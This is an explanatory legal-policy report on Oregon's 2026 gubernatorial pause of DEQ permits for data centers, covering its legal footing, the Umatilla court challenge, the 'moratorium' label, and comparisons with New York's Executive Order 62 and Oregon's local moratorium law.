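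1. A moratorium changes what people may do with their land, so it needs a statute or a local ordinance.
2. The letter changes nothing of that kind. State law already prohibits building a large data center without an air permit.
3. DEQ decides when to work on each application, and the governor heads the executive branch to which DEQ belongs.
4. The governor can therefore tell DEQ to leave data center permits until July.

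The first two steps are fairly solid. The third holds for ordinary management. If DEQ were short of permit writers, it could assign them to pulp mills before data centers, and few people would call that a moratorium.

The fourth step is the weak one. DEQ's staff keep drafting data center permits during the pause, which is most of the technical work, so the pause does not free them for other work. The argument also has no obvious limit. If control over timing justifies a nine-month pause, it could justify a nine-year one, which would amount to the governor banning data centers without asking the Legislature.

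Oregon's land-use statutes make the distinction harder to defend. They define a moratorium as a pattern or practice of delaying or stopping the permits needed for construction, which comes close to describing the permit pause. The definition applies to local governments, so it does not make DEQ's conduct unlawful, but it shows that the Legislature has seen stopping permits as a way to stop development.

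The state-land pause has a stronger legal basis because the state was acting as a landowner, and a landowner can usually decline to sell. DEQ is acting as a regulator, and the companies need its permission to use land they already own.

### Who can dismiss the DEQ director

Feldon answers to the Environmental Quality Commission. Under Oregon Revised Statutes § 468.040, the commission appoints the director, who holds office "at the pleasure of the commission", so it can dismiss her without proving misconduct.

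The Legislature could have let the governor appoint Feldon, as it did with the director of the state's Department of Energy. According to the State of Oregon's *Agency Head & Board/Commission Appointment Requirements* (2023), the governor appoints the energy director, subject to Senate confirmation, while the commission appoints Feldon.

The governor does control who sits on the commission. She appoints its five members to four-year terms with the Senate's consent. A state law, *ORS § 468.010*, also lets the governor remove them, and its removal clause does not require a reason. Kotek appointed the newest member, Ann Gravatt of Portland, to a term that began in February 2026.

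If Feldon had refused to follow the letter, Kotek could have asked the commission to overrule her. If the commission had also refused, Kotek could have removed three members and appointed replacements who agreed with her, though the Senate would have had to confirm them. This process would have been slow and embarrassing, but a director who knows it is possible has a strong reason to cooperate.

*ORS 468.045* says that DEQ's director "shall" administer and enforce the state's environmental laws, "subject to policy direction by the Environmental Quality Commission". That sentence does not mention the governor. The state can reply that DEQ is part of the executive branch and that Oregon's constitution gives the governor the "chief executive power". But the constitution also requires the governor to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed, and the petitioners can quote that requirement.

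The commission could strengthen the state's position by adopting the pause as its own policy. The published accounts do not mention a vote to do so.

Kotek has directed this kind of agency before. In July 2025 she told the Department of Land Conservation and Development to pause new rules on farm stands, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *DLCD to postpone issuing proposed draft rules* (2025). Five months earlier she had written to all agency directors with new expectations for how they make rules, according to an Oregon DEQ report. These examples show that agencies are used to taking instructions from her by letter or announcement, but they are weaker evidence about permits. Nobody had applied for the farm stand rules, whereas a company with a pending permit application has asked DEQ for a decision about its own project.

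### Is an applicant entitled to a decision?

The case against the pause is that the law entitles an applicant to a decision, that a general halt is not a decision on the application, and that a court can make DEQ act.

DEQ's permit statutes support the first premise. ORS 468.070 lists grounds on which the department may refuse a permit, such as a false statement in the application or a violation of environmental law or the commission's rules. All of them concern the applicant or the site, and none covers a governor's wish for time to consider policy.

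Oregon Rural Action, which supports the pause, said that approval of Amazon's air permit at Boardman was ultimately at Feldon's discretion, according to The Corvallis Advocate. She has discretion over whether an application meets the standards and what conditions to attach. Declining to consider an application at all would require much broader discretion.

The state's best reply is that an applicant may be entitled to a decision without being entitled to one by a particular date. Deadlines are common elsewhere in Oregon law. A city, for example, generally has 120 days to decide on a complete land-use application. The federal Clean Air Act also has deadlines for some permits, but they do little for a typical data center:

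| Permit | Federal deadline for a decision | Does it help a typical Oregon data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction approval for a very large new source in an area with clean air | One year from a complete application | No, its emissions are too low |
| Title V permit | Generally 18 months from a complete application | No, it does not need this permit |
| ACDP for a source below the Title V threshold | None | No |

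Data centers fall in the last row because they must stay below the Title V threshold, according to Oregon DEQ's *Air Quality Permitting Presentation* (2026).

The one-year deadline could apply to an ACDP for a campus with a large gas-fired power plant, because DEQ also uses ACDPs for that kind of federal approval. Even then, the pause might not make DEQ miss the deadline. If DEQ had received a complete application on 1 September 2026, it would have until 1 September 2027 to decide, two months after the pause ends. An application completed in January 2026 would be a problem, because its deadline would fall in the middle of the pause.

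The best-known time limits for water permits apply to the companies. *1200-Z renewal application submittal deadline extension* (Wigal, 2025) quotes a state rule that requires them to apply at least 180 days before they need an NPDES permit and at least 60 days before they need a WPCF permit. The rule gives DEQ time to review an application but does not guarantee a decision by the end of that period.

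OPB's account of the petition does not mention a state deadline for ACDPs. If there is none, the petitioners have to show that DEQ's reason for waiting is unlawful or that the wait is unreasonable.

### Is a general halt a decision?

The petition calls the pause a "categorical suspension". Attorneys for the city and county argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any of DEQ's rules, so the agency should keep judging each application on its merits.

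The state could agree that the pause decides nothing, since DEQ has refused nobody and will consider every application in July. That is a reasonable description of what DEQ is doing, but applicants have no refusal to appeal while they wait. If DEQ refused them, they could ask for a hearing and then go to court.

The petitioners' point about rules may be stronger than it looks. Oregon's Administrative Procedures Act defines a rule broadly, as an agency directive or statement of general applicability that carries out law or policy. Agencies normally have to give notice and take comments before adopting one. The pause on data center permits until July applies generally and carries out a policy, so a court could find that DEQ has in effect adopted a rule without following that procedure.

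The act exempts internal management directives, but only those that do not substantially affect the interests of the public. The state would probably say that a letter from the governor to an agency head is an internal management directive. But both sides expect the pause to have a significant effect. Amazon says it will halt billions of dollars of investment, and supporters of the pause say it will protect Oregonians from the industry until the Legislature can act.

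The act also exempts the governor's executive orders. The state could argue that the letter is an executive order in substance, but it would have to explain why Kotek did not issue it as one. The exemption might also protect only her instruction, not what DEQ does in response.

Kotek could suspend an agency's rules directly if she declared a state of emergency. Oregon law defines an emergency to include events that threaten widespread financial loss, and Umatilla's council used that language in October when it declared its own emergency over the pause. The council's declaration does not bind DEQ, but members hoped it would persuade Kotek to change her mind, win other towns' support or prepare the way for legal action. The published accounts do not mention a state declaration about data centers, and it would be hard to describe an industry that has grown in Oregon for twenty years as a sudden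 emergency.

A more practical option is for the commission to adopt a temporary rule, which it can do without the usual notice if it finds that waiting would seriously harm the public interest. Such a rule can last up to 180 days, so one that took effect on 2 January 2027 could run until the pause ends. The commission would still need authority under its own statutes to suspend the permits, but the state would no longer have to defend a policy set out only in a letter.

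### What a court could order

The third premise is the easiest to support. *ORS 183.490* lets a court order an agency to act if the agency unlawfully refuses to decide or unreasonably delays.

A recent case suggests that judges take such claims seriously. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2024) held that a lower court was wrong to dismiss a claim that a state department had failed to adopt a required rule for reducing bacterial pollution in the Tillamook Bay watershed. It reached that conclusion even though the department had issued no final order for a court to review. DEQ's pause produces no final order either, so the decision helps Umatilla. The court also held that the claimant had to sue under the Administrative Procedures Act and could not separately seek a general declaration of the law.

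A win for Umatilla might not produce any permits. In *Bay River v. Environmental Quality Commission* (1976), a case involving DEQ's own commission, the Court of Appeals held that a judge in a delay case could only order the agency to move faster. Umatilla's petition fits that limit because it asks for DEQ to resume processing, not for a permit. If the judge agreed, DEQ would open public comment on the finished drafts and could still refuse any application that failed its standards.

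The state may first argue that Umatilla and the county are the wrong petitioners. Data center companies file most of the applications, and OPB names no company as a party to the petition. The local governments would have to show that the pause harms them directly. They can point to the payments they expect from developers, and the letter also covers wastewater permits that cities hold themselves. The city would have a stronger claim if it had its own wastewater application pending at DEQ, but OPB's report does not mention one.

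### Is nine months too long?

The state's best defense against a claim of unreasonable delay is that the pause is short. It had lasted 33 days when the city and county filed their petition on 11 November. Many applicants had lost no time, because DEQ was still working on their drafts. The longest wait would be about nine months, plus any time in the queue afterwards.

DEQ could add that its permits often run late. It told legislators that 71% of its ACDPs and 45% of its Title V permits were current in September 2025, against a target of 80% for each. In October 2025, 54% of its NPDES permits were past their expiration dates but still in effect.

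These figures help the state less than they seem to. They mostly describe renewals. A factory waiting for a renewal can usually keep running under its old permit, but a company waiting for its first permit cannot build. And a backlog builds up when an agency has more work than it can finish, whereas DEQ is holding these permits on purpose.

A fixed deadline would make the challenge much simpler. In August 2026, a federal judge in Oregon halted a Defense Department freeze on wind project reviews. The judge found that the groups suing were likely to show that the department had missed its review deadlines, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*. That case involved a federal agency and federal law, so it does not bind an Oregon court in a case against DEQ. A data center with an ordinary ACDP application also has no federal deadline to rely on.

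The petitioners would therefore do better to argue that DEQ has unlawfully refused to act. The length of the pause would then matter much less, because if a governor's interest in future legislation is not a lawful reason to hold an application, it doesn't justify a one-month hold any more than a nine-month one. The state would answer that a postponement with an end date is not a refusal. A judge could reasonably accept either view, but the petitioners' is somewhat stronger, because DEQ has given no reason for the pause based on its own statutes or on any particular application.

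### Amazon's complaint about consultation

Amazon's complaint that Kotek did not properly consult affected workers, businesses and towns has some local support. Officials in eastern and central Oregon told OPB that they felt blindsided.

The complaint describes the events fairly. Kotek did not announce the letter, and her advisory committee's public listening sessions were about data center policy in general.

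Whether the pause legally required public notice and comment depends on whether it is a rule. A governor does not normally have to consult anyone before writing to an agency. But if a court decided that DEQ had adopted a rule without notice and comment, it could strike the pause down for lack of them alone. DEQ could then propose the same policy with proper notice, though that might take much of the time the pause has left.

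### The state of the challenge in December 2026

Sparrow declined to comment on the petition when OPB asked DEQ about it in November. News coverage of the dispute through 6 December does not mention a ruling, a formal opinion from Oregon's attorney general, or a response from the federal government.

The case may continue after the pause ends. Courts often dismiss a dispute once it no longer has any practical effect, but an Oregon statute, ORS 14.175, lets them rule on a public body's policy after it has ended if the same thing could happen again and would probably be over before a court could review it. The pause might qualify because it lasts only nine months and a governor could repeat it by writing another letter.

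## Why reporters called it a de facto moratorium

Only the trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD) used the phrase "de facto data center moratorium", in its headline about the October letter. Other reporters used words that meant much the same, but most avoided saying outright that Kotek had imposed a moratorium, which her office had said the state had no authority to do.

### Ban, moratorium and pause

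A ban forbids a kind of development, usually with no end date. North Plains is working toward a ban on data centers. Megaw reported that this would require changes to the city's land-use code, public hearings and advance notice.

A moratorium is a temporary legal ban on development, and a de facto (Latin for "in fact") moratorium has the same result without such a ban.

The October letter tells DEQ to withhold air permits, but it does not forbid developers to do anything. A developer who broke ground on a large Oregon data center in December 2026 without an air permit would violate the state's long-standing rule against building without one. Under a ban or a moratorium, the developer would violate the ban or moratorium itself. If the permit pause does stop construction, it is therefore a de facto moratorium.

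### What each outlet wrote

| Outlet | Words for the permit pause |
|---|---|
| DCD | "de facto data center moratorium" |
| Oregon Capital Chronicle, reprinted by The Corvallis Advocate | Kotek "effectively issued a moratorium" |
| OPB, 13 October | Kotek "expands" a moratorium; the letter would "effectively pause most data center development" |
| OPB, 22 October | "what amounts to a statewide data center moratorium" |
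| OPB, 18 November | "a governor-led pause" |
| Daily Tidings (McNamara) | Kotek "freezes" permits |

Udinmwen's headline about Umatilla's emergency used the word "ban", which is the least accurate term because the pause has an end date and does not itself forbid anything.

OPB's "expands" is also questionable because it implies that the state-land pause was the first moratorium and the permit pause is a larger version of it. A developer could avoid the state-land pause by buying land elsewhere, but moving to private land does not remove the need for a DEQ permit. The developers of the Salem project submitted plans for a data center on private land, according to States Newsroom's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026).

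Politicians and pollsters used the words loosely too. OPB said its own poll showed support for a "temporary ban", another name for a moratorium. It also reported that both candidates for governor favored a moratorium, although Drazan had said she opposed an "arbitrary" one.

Kotek called her measure a "time limited pause". She had good reason to avoid the word "moratorium", because Umatilla's attorneys could have quoted it in court alongside her office's August statement. But a judge will decide the case by what DEQ is doing with the applications, not by the label.

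### The argument behind the label

OPB based its description on the permits that hyperscale data centers need, whether they are on public or private land. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A new large data center needs an air or water permit from DEQ before construction starts.
2. DEQ will not issue any of these permits before July 2027.
3. Therefore no new large data center can start construction in Oregon before then.

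Nearly every large data center needs a state air permit because it has diesel generators. A site with enough batteries to do without generators might not need one, and in Lane County a regional agency issues air permits instead of the state.

Indian reservations are another exception because the US Environmental Protection Agency, not DEQ, generally issues air and wastewater permits there. A developer on a reservation would probably not need the permits that Kotek paused. The Umatilla Indian Reservation is in Umatilla County, near the state's largest group of data centers, but the published accounts of the pause do not mention a data center planned on any reservation.

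DEQ stops at the public comment stage, which supports the second premise. However, a company with an existing campus can make certain small changes by notice, without DEQ issuing anything, which weakens the argument.

The conclusion is too broad because it leaves out developers who got their permits before 9 October. They can start new buildings during the pause, so construction could still be under way in Boardman this winter.

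"Development" in OPB's sentence is also slightly too broad, since it normally includes buying land and seeking local approval, which the pause allows. The pause stops only the construction of large data centers that did not have their permits in time.

### Whether it is statewide

"Statewide" is a fair description of the pause's geographic reach, because all 39 campuses on DEQ's list are in places where DEQ issues the permits. Under a local moratorium, a developer can look for a site across the city or county line.

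"Statewide" would mislead readers who took it to mean that every data center project in Oregon had stopped. OPB's "most" is better, though nobody has published a count of Oregon projects by permit status to check it against.

The effect of the pause also grows with time. The day after the letter, it held up only the projects that were ready for a permit. By June 2027, it will also be holding up projects that would have received permits over the winter and spring, and some of the construction already permitted will have finished, so "de facto moratorium" will probably fit the situation in Oregon better then than it did in October.

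### Oregon's law on local moratoriums

Oregon has had a law on formal moratoriums, Oregon Revised Statutes (ORS) 197.505 to 197.540, since 1980. It applies to cities, counties and special districts, which are local bodies that provide services such as water or sewers. Lawmakers found that a moratorium in one place could harm property owners and the housing and economic plans of other local governments, but that a limited one could be "both necessary and desirable".

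Before adopting a moratorium, a local government must:

- notify the state's Department of Land Conservation and Development at least 45 days before the final public hearing
- hold that hearing
- make written findings that justify the moratorium

The findings have to show either a coming shortage of public facilities, such as sewers, or a "compelling need". A compelling need is the more natural basis for halting data centers while officials write new rules. To show this need on urban land, the local government has to show that existing law cannot prevent "irrevocable public harm" and explain why other methods would not work. It also has to find that the harm outweighs the effects on other local governments and that it has the resources to finish the new rules in time.

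The time limits depend on the justification:

| Basis for the moratorium | First period | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling need, urban land | Up to 120 days | Up to six months each |
| Compelling need, rural land | No fixed limit, but the local government needs a work plan and schedule | No fixed limit |
| Shortage of public facilities | Up to six months after it adopts a plan to fix the shortage, which it must do within 60 days | Up to three, of six months each |

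A moratorium based on a shortage could therefore last about 26 months in all. To extend one, or an urban moratorium based on compelling need, the local government must hold another hearing and find that the problem still exists and that the government is making reasonable progress toward solving it.

Hillsboro's 120-day moratorium is the longest first period the law allows for a moratorium based on compelling need on urban land. Counted from its adoption on 27 July, it would expire around 24 November unless the city extended it. Walker reports in *Data center pause renewed* that a local data center moratorium in Hood River was up for renewal the same month.

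### How the permit pause would fare under the local rules

These rules do not bind Kotek, but they show what she avoided by using a letter, which she issued without public notice. Under the 45-day notice rule, a city planning a final hearing on 9 October would have had to notify the state by 25 August.

The pause's length would be less of a problem, because a 120-day moratorium that began on 9 October would end on 6 February 2027, and one six-month extension would be enough to reach 1 July.

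The findings would be the hardest to make. Kotek's stated wish for time to settle a policy falls well short of showing irrevocable harm. She could have made a stronger case by noting that DEQ had not modeled a blackout across a cluster of data centers. That would be a plausible reason to call existing rules inadequate, at least in the Lower Umatilla Basin, but a less convincing reason to halt a single data center elsewhere in the state.

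### When withholding permits counts as a moratorium

The local law also covers governments that stop development without declaring a moratorium. Under ORS 197.524, a local government that engages in a "pattern or practice" of delaying or stopping construction permits must adopt either a formal moratorium or a public facilities strategy, which is a plan for managing growth while public facilities are in short supply. The rule does not apply when the permits conflict with the local government's own land-use plan or regulations.

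Suppose a mayor wrote to the city's building department and told it to issue no permits for data centers until July. If the department complied, and the city's plan otherwise allowed the data centers, the city would probably have to adopt one of those two measures rather than rely on the mayor's letter.

ORS 197.524 creates a duty to formalize a halt, but the current statute does not define "moratorium." An earlier version did, and the state's Land Use Board of Appeals referred to that definition in a 1990 decision.

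The duty applies to local governments, a term that does not include DEQ. Under these statutes, one state agency receives notice of a proposed moratorium, and any state agency may ask the Land Use Board of Appeals to review a moratorium. A separate section, ORS 197.180, requires state agencies to make their programs compatible with local land-use plans but gives them no procedure for adopting a moratorium.

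Lawmakers may have written the law for cities and counties because those governments normally decide whether a building can go up. Still, ORS 197.524 supports the reporters' choice of words, because it would require a city that did what DEQ is doing to adopt a moratorium or a substitute for one.

### New York's Executive Order 62

New York also stopped data centers by having its environmental regulator withhold permits, but Governor Kathy Hochul used a formal order and called it a moratorium. The title of Executive Order No. 62, which she signed on 14 July 2026, includes the words "Establishing a Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers" (ISOC LIVE, 2026, *New York State E.O. 62*).

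The order requires New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to set aside, without deciding, certain applications for new or expanding data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts of electricity. It applies only to discretionary approvals, in which officials use their judgment about whether to grant a permit and on what conditions. It does not apply to local government permits, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. A similar exemption in Oregon would make clear that the pause does not cover a hospital that wants its own server building.

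Lawyers disagreed about the "moratorium" label in New York too. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* accepted the governor's description of the order as a moratorium. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that, despite such headlines, the order was "not a blanket prohibition" on construction.

Oregon's pause, which its governor does not call a moratorium, covers much smaller data centers than New York's. A new 30-megawatt data center with enough diesel generators to back up its full load would be below New York's threshold and could get its permits there. In Oregon, its generators would far exceed the 3,000-horsepower limit, so it would need an air permit and could not get one until July.

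New York's pause is also less strict than Oregon's for applications already under way. PoliticsNY's *New York pauses permits for largest data centers* (2026) reported that the order covers only applications that the state had not declared complete before Hochul signed it. DEC generally declares an application complete before it asks for public comment. Amazon's application at Boardman had already gone out for comment when Kotek wrote her letter, so a project at the same stage in New York would probably have been exempt.

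New York's pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes an environmental study of data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Governor Hochul has said the study will take about a year, and *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Kosek and Lee, 2026) uses that length in its title. But another law firm, Phillips Lytle (2026), pointed out that the order sets no deadline for the study, although the governor's press release described a moratorium of up to one year.

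Oregon's pause, by contrast, ends on a fixed date, with no condition attached. Developers can plan around 1 July more easily than around a study that may run late. But a pause tied to the advisory committee's report would have ended on 2 December, when the committee submitted it.

New York's order is probably still in force as of 6 December 2026. No account of it reports that the study is finished. In a related proceeding on connecting data centers to the grid, the Department of Public Service has until 31 December to hold a technical conference and until 12 February 2027 to publish a white paper.

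New York's lawmakers had already passed a bill for a one-year pause on data centers that use 20 megawatts or more, with rules on public hearings, electricity rates and renewable energy. Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the bill. By May 2026, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid, about twice the backup power at all of Oregon's permitted campuses.

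Kotek had no bill to sign in October because the Legislature does not meet in regular session until January. This helps explain why she used an informal measure, but it does not add to her authority. Davis Wright Tremaine also questioned Hochul's authority, including whether her order creates new regulation without the usual rulemaking. A formal executive order is clearer than a letter, but it can face much the same legal challenge.

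### The three-year pause that campaigners want

Food & Water Watch, Oregon Rural Action and Columbia Riverkeeper back a law that would pause new data center development in Oregon for three years. They call it the Responsible Data Center Development Act, the same name as a separate New York bill that would impose a one-year pause.

Kotek spoke at the campaigners' rally in September but did not endorse a pause as long or as broad as theirs, States Newsroom reported. The three-year bill that four Democrats plan for the 2027 session may be the campaigners' proposal or something close to it. In October, DCD reported that a Virginia senator had also proposed a three-year statewide moratorium.

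A statute could forbid construction itself, even of data centers that use batteries instead of diesel or get their air permits from the Lane County agency. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include expansions and projects that already have permits. If they exempted both, Amazon could keep adding buildings to its existing campuses, and the three-year moratorium could stop less construction in eastern Oregon than the permit pause does.

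### The measures compared

| Measure | Legal form | Scope | Threshold | Length | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's permit pause | Governor's letter to DEQ | DEQ permits for new or expanding data centers, and related city and county wastewater permits | None reported; affects sites that need a permit | 9 October 2026 to 1 July 2027 | DEQ withholds permits that existing law requires |
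| Local moratorium in Oregon | Formal act of a city, county or special district | Construction or land development in its own area | Set locally | See the limits above | Local government withholds approvals |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | Executive order | Discretionary state environmental approvals for new or expanding data centers | 50 megawatts | Until the environmental study is complete | DEC sets applications aside |
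| Oregon's proposed Responsible Data Center Development Act | Statute, if lawmakers pass it | New data center development statewide | None reported | Three years | Courts could enforce it |

### What it means for developers

A developer who needs a permit in March 2027 cannot get one under either a moratorium or the permit pause. But the developer can know more in advance under a well-drafted moratorium, because it states which projects it covers and what happens to pending applications. Under the pause, a developer with an unusual project has to ask DEQ whether it is covered, and DEQ has not published criteria for deciding.

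The permit pause can also be changed faster than a local moratorium. The Oregon Court of Appeals held in 2008 that a local government cannot amend a moratorium without following the procedure for adopting one, according to a case note in Public.Law's *ORS 197.520*. Kotek could presumably widen, narrow or extend the pause with another letter. That could help a developer who persuades her to make an exception, but it makes the 1 July end date less certain.

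The label could matter in construction contracts, many of which excuse delays caused by a change in the law. A new statute would clearly qualify, but a letter telling an agency to withhold permits might not, because it leaves the law on permits unchanged. A builder and a developer could then disagree over who pays for the delay.

### What it means for residents

Residents who oppose data centers got a halt within weeks of the September rally, without waiting for a vote in the Legislature, but the protection is weak. If DEQ issued a permit to a data center in March, a neighbor could still challenge it for breaking air pollution rules, but probably could not get it struck down for breaking the governor's instruction, because the letter does not change the legal standards for a permit. A permit that broke a statutory moratorium would be much easier to challenge.

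Residents who support data centers or work in construction had no hearing where they could object before the pause began, although the local moratorium law would have given them one.

### What it means for local governments

A city that wants to keep data centers out still has reason to adopt its own moratorium or ban. The permit pause may not cover small sites, and it ends in July whether or not the city has finished new zoning rules.

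A city that wants data centers cannot opt out of Kotek's pause. Umatilla's city manager, David Stockdale, told the council that the city should not have to wait until "investments are abandoned, jobs are lost" before acting, OPB reported. If a neighboring city's moratorium, adopted on compelling-need grounds, had hurt Umatilla, the council could have asked the Land Use Board of Appeals to check whether that city had weighed the harm to other local governments. The board can invalidate a moratorium that breaks the rules, and circuit courts cannot review one. Because Kotek's pause is not a local moratorium, Umatilla went to circuit court instead, where its case is about what a governor may tell DEQ to do.
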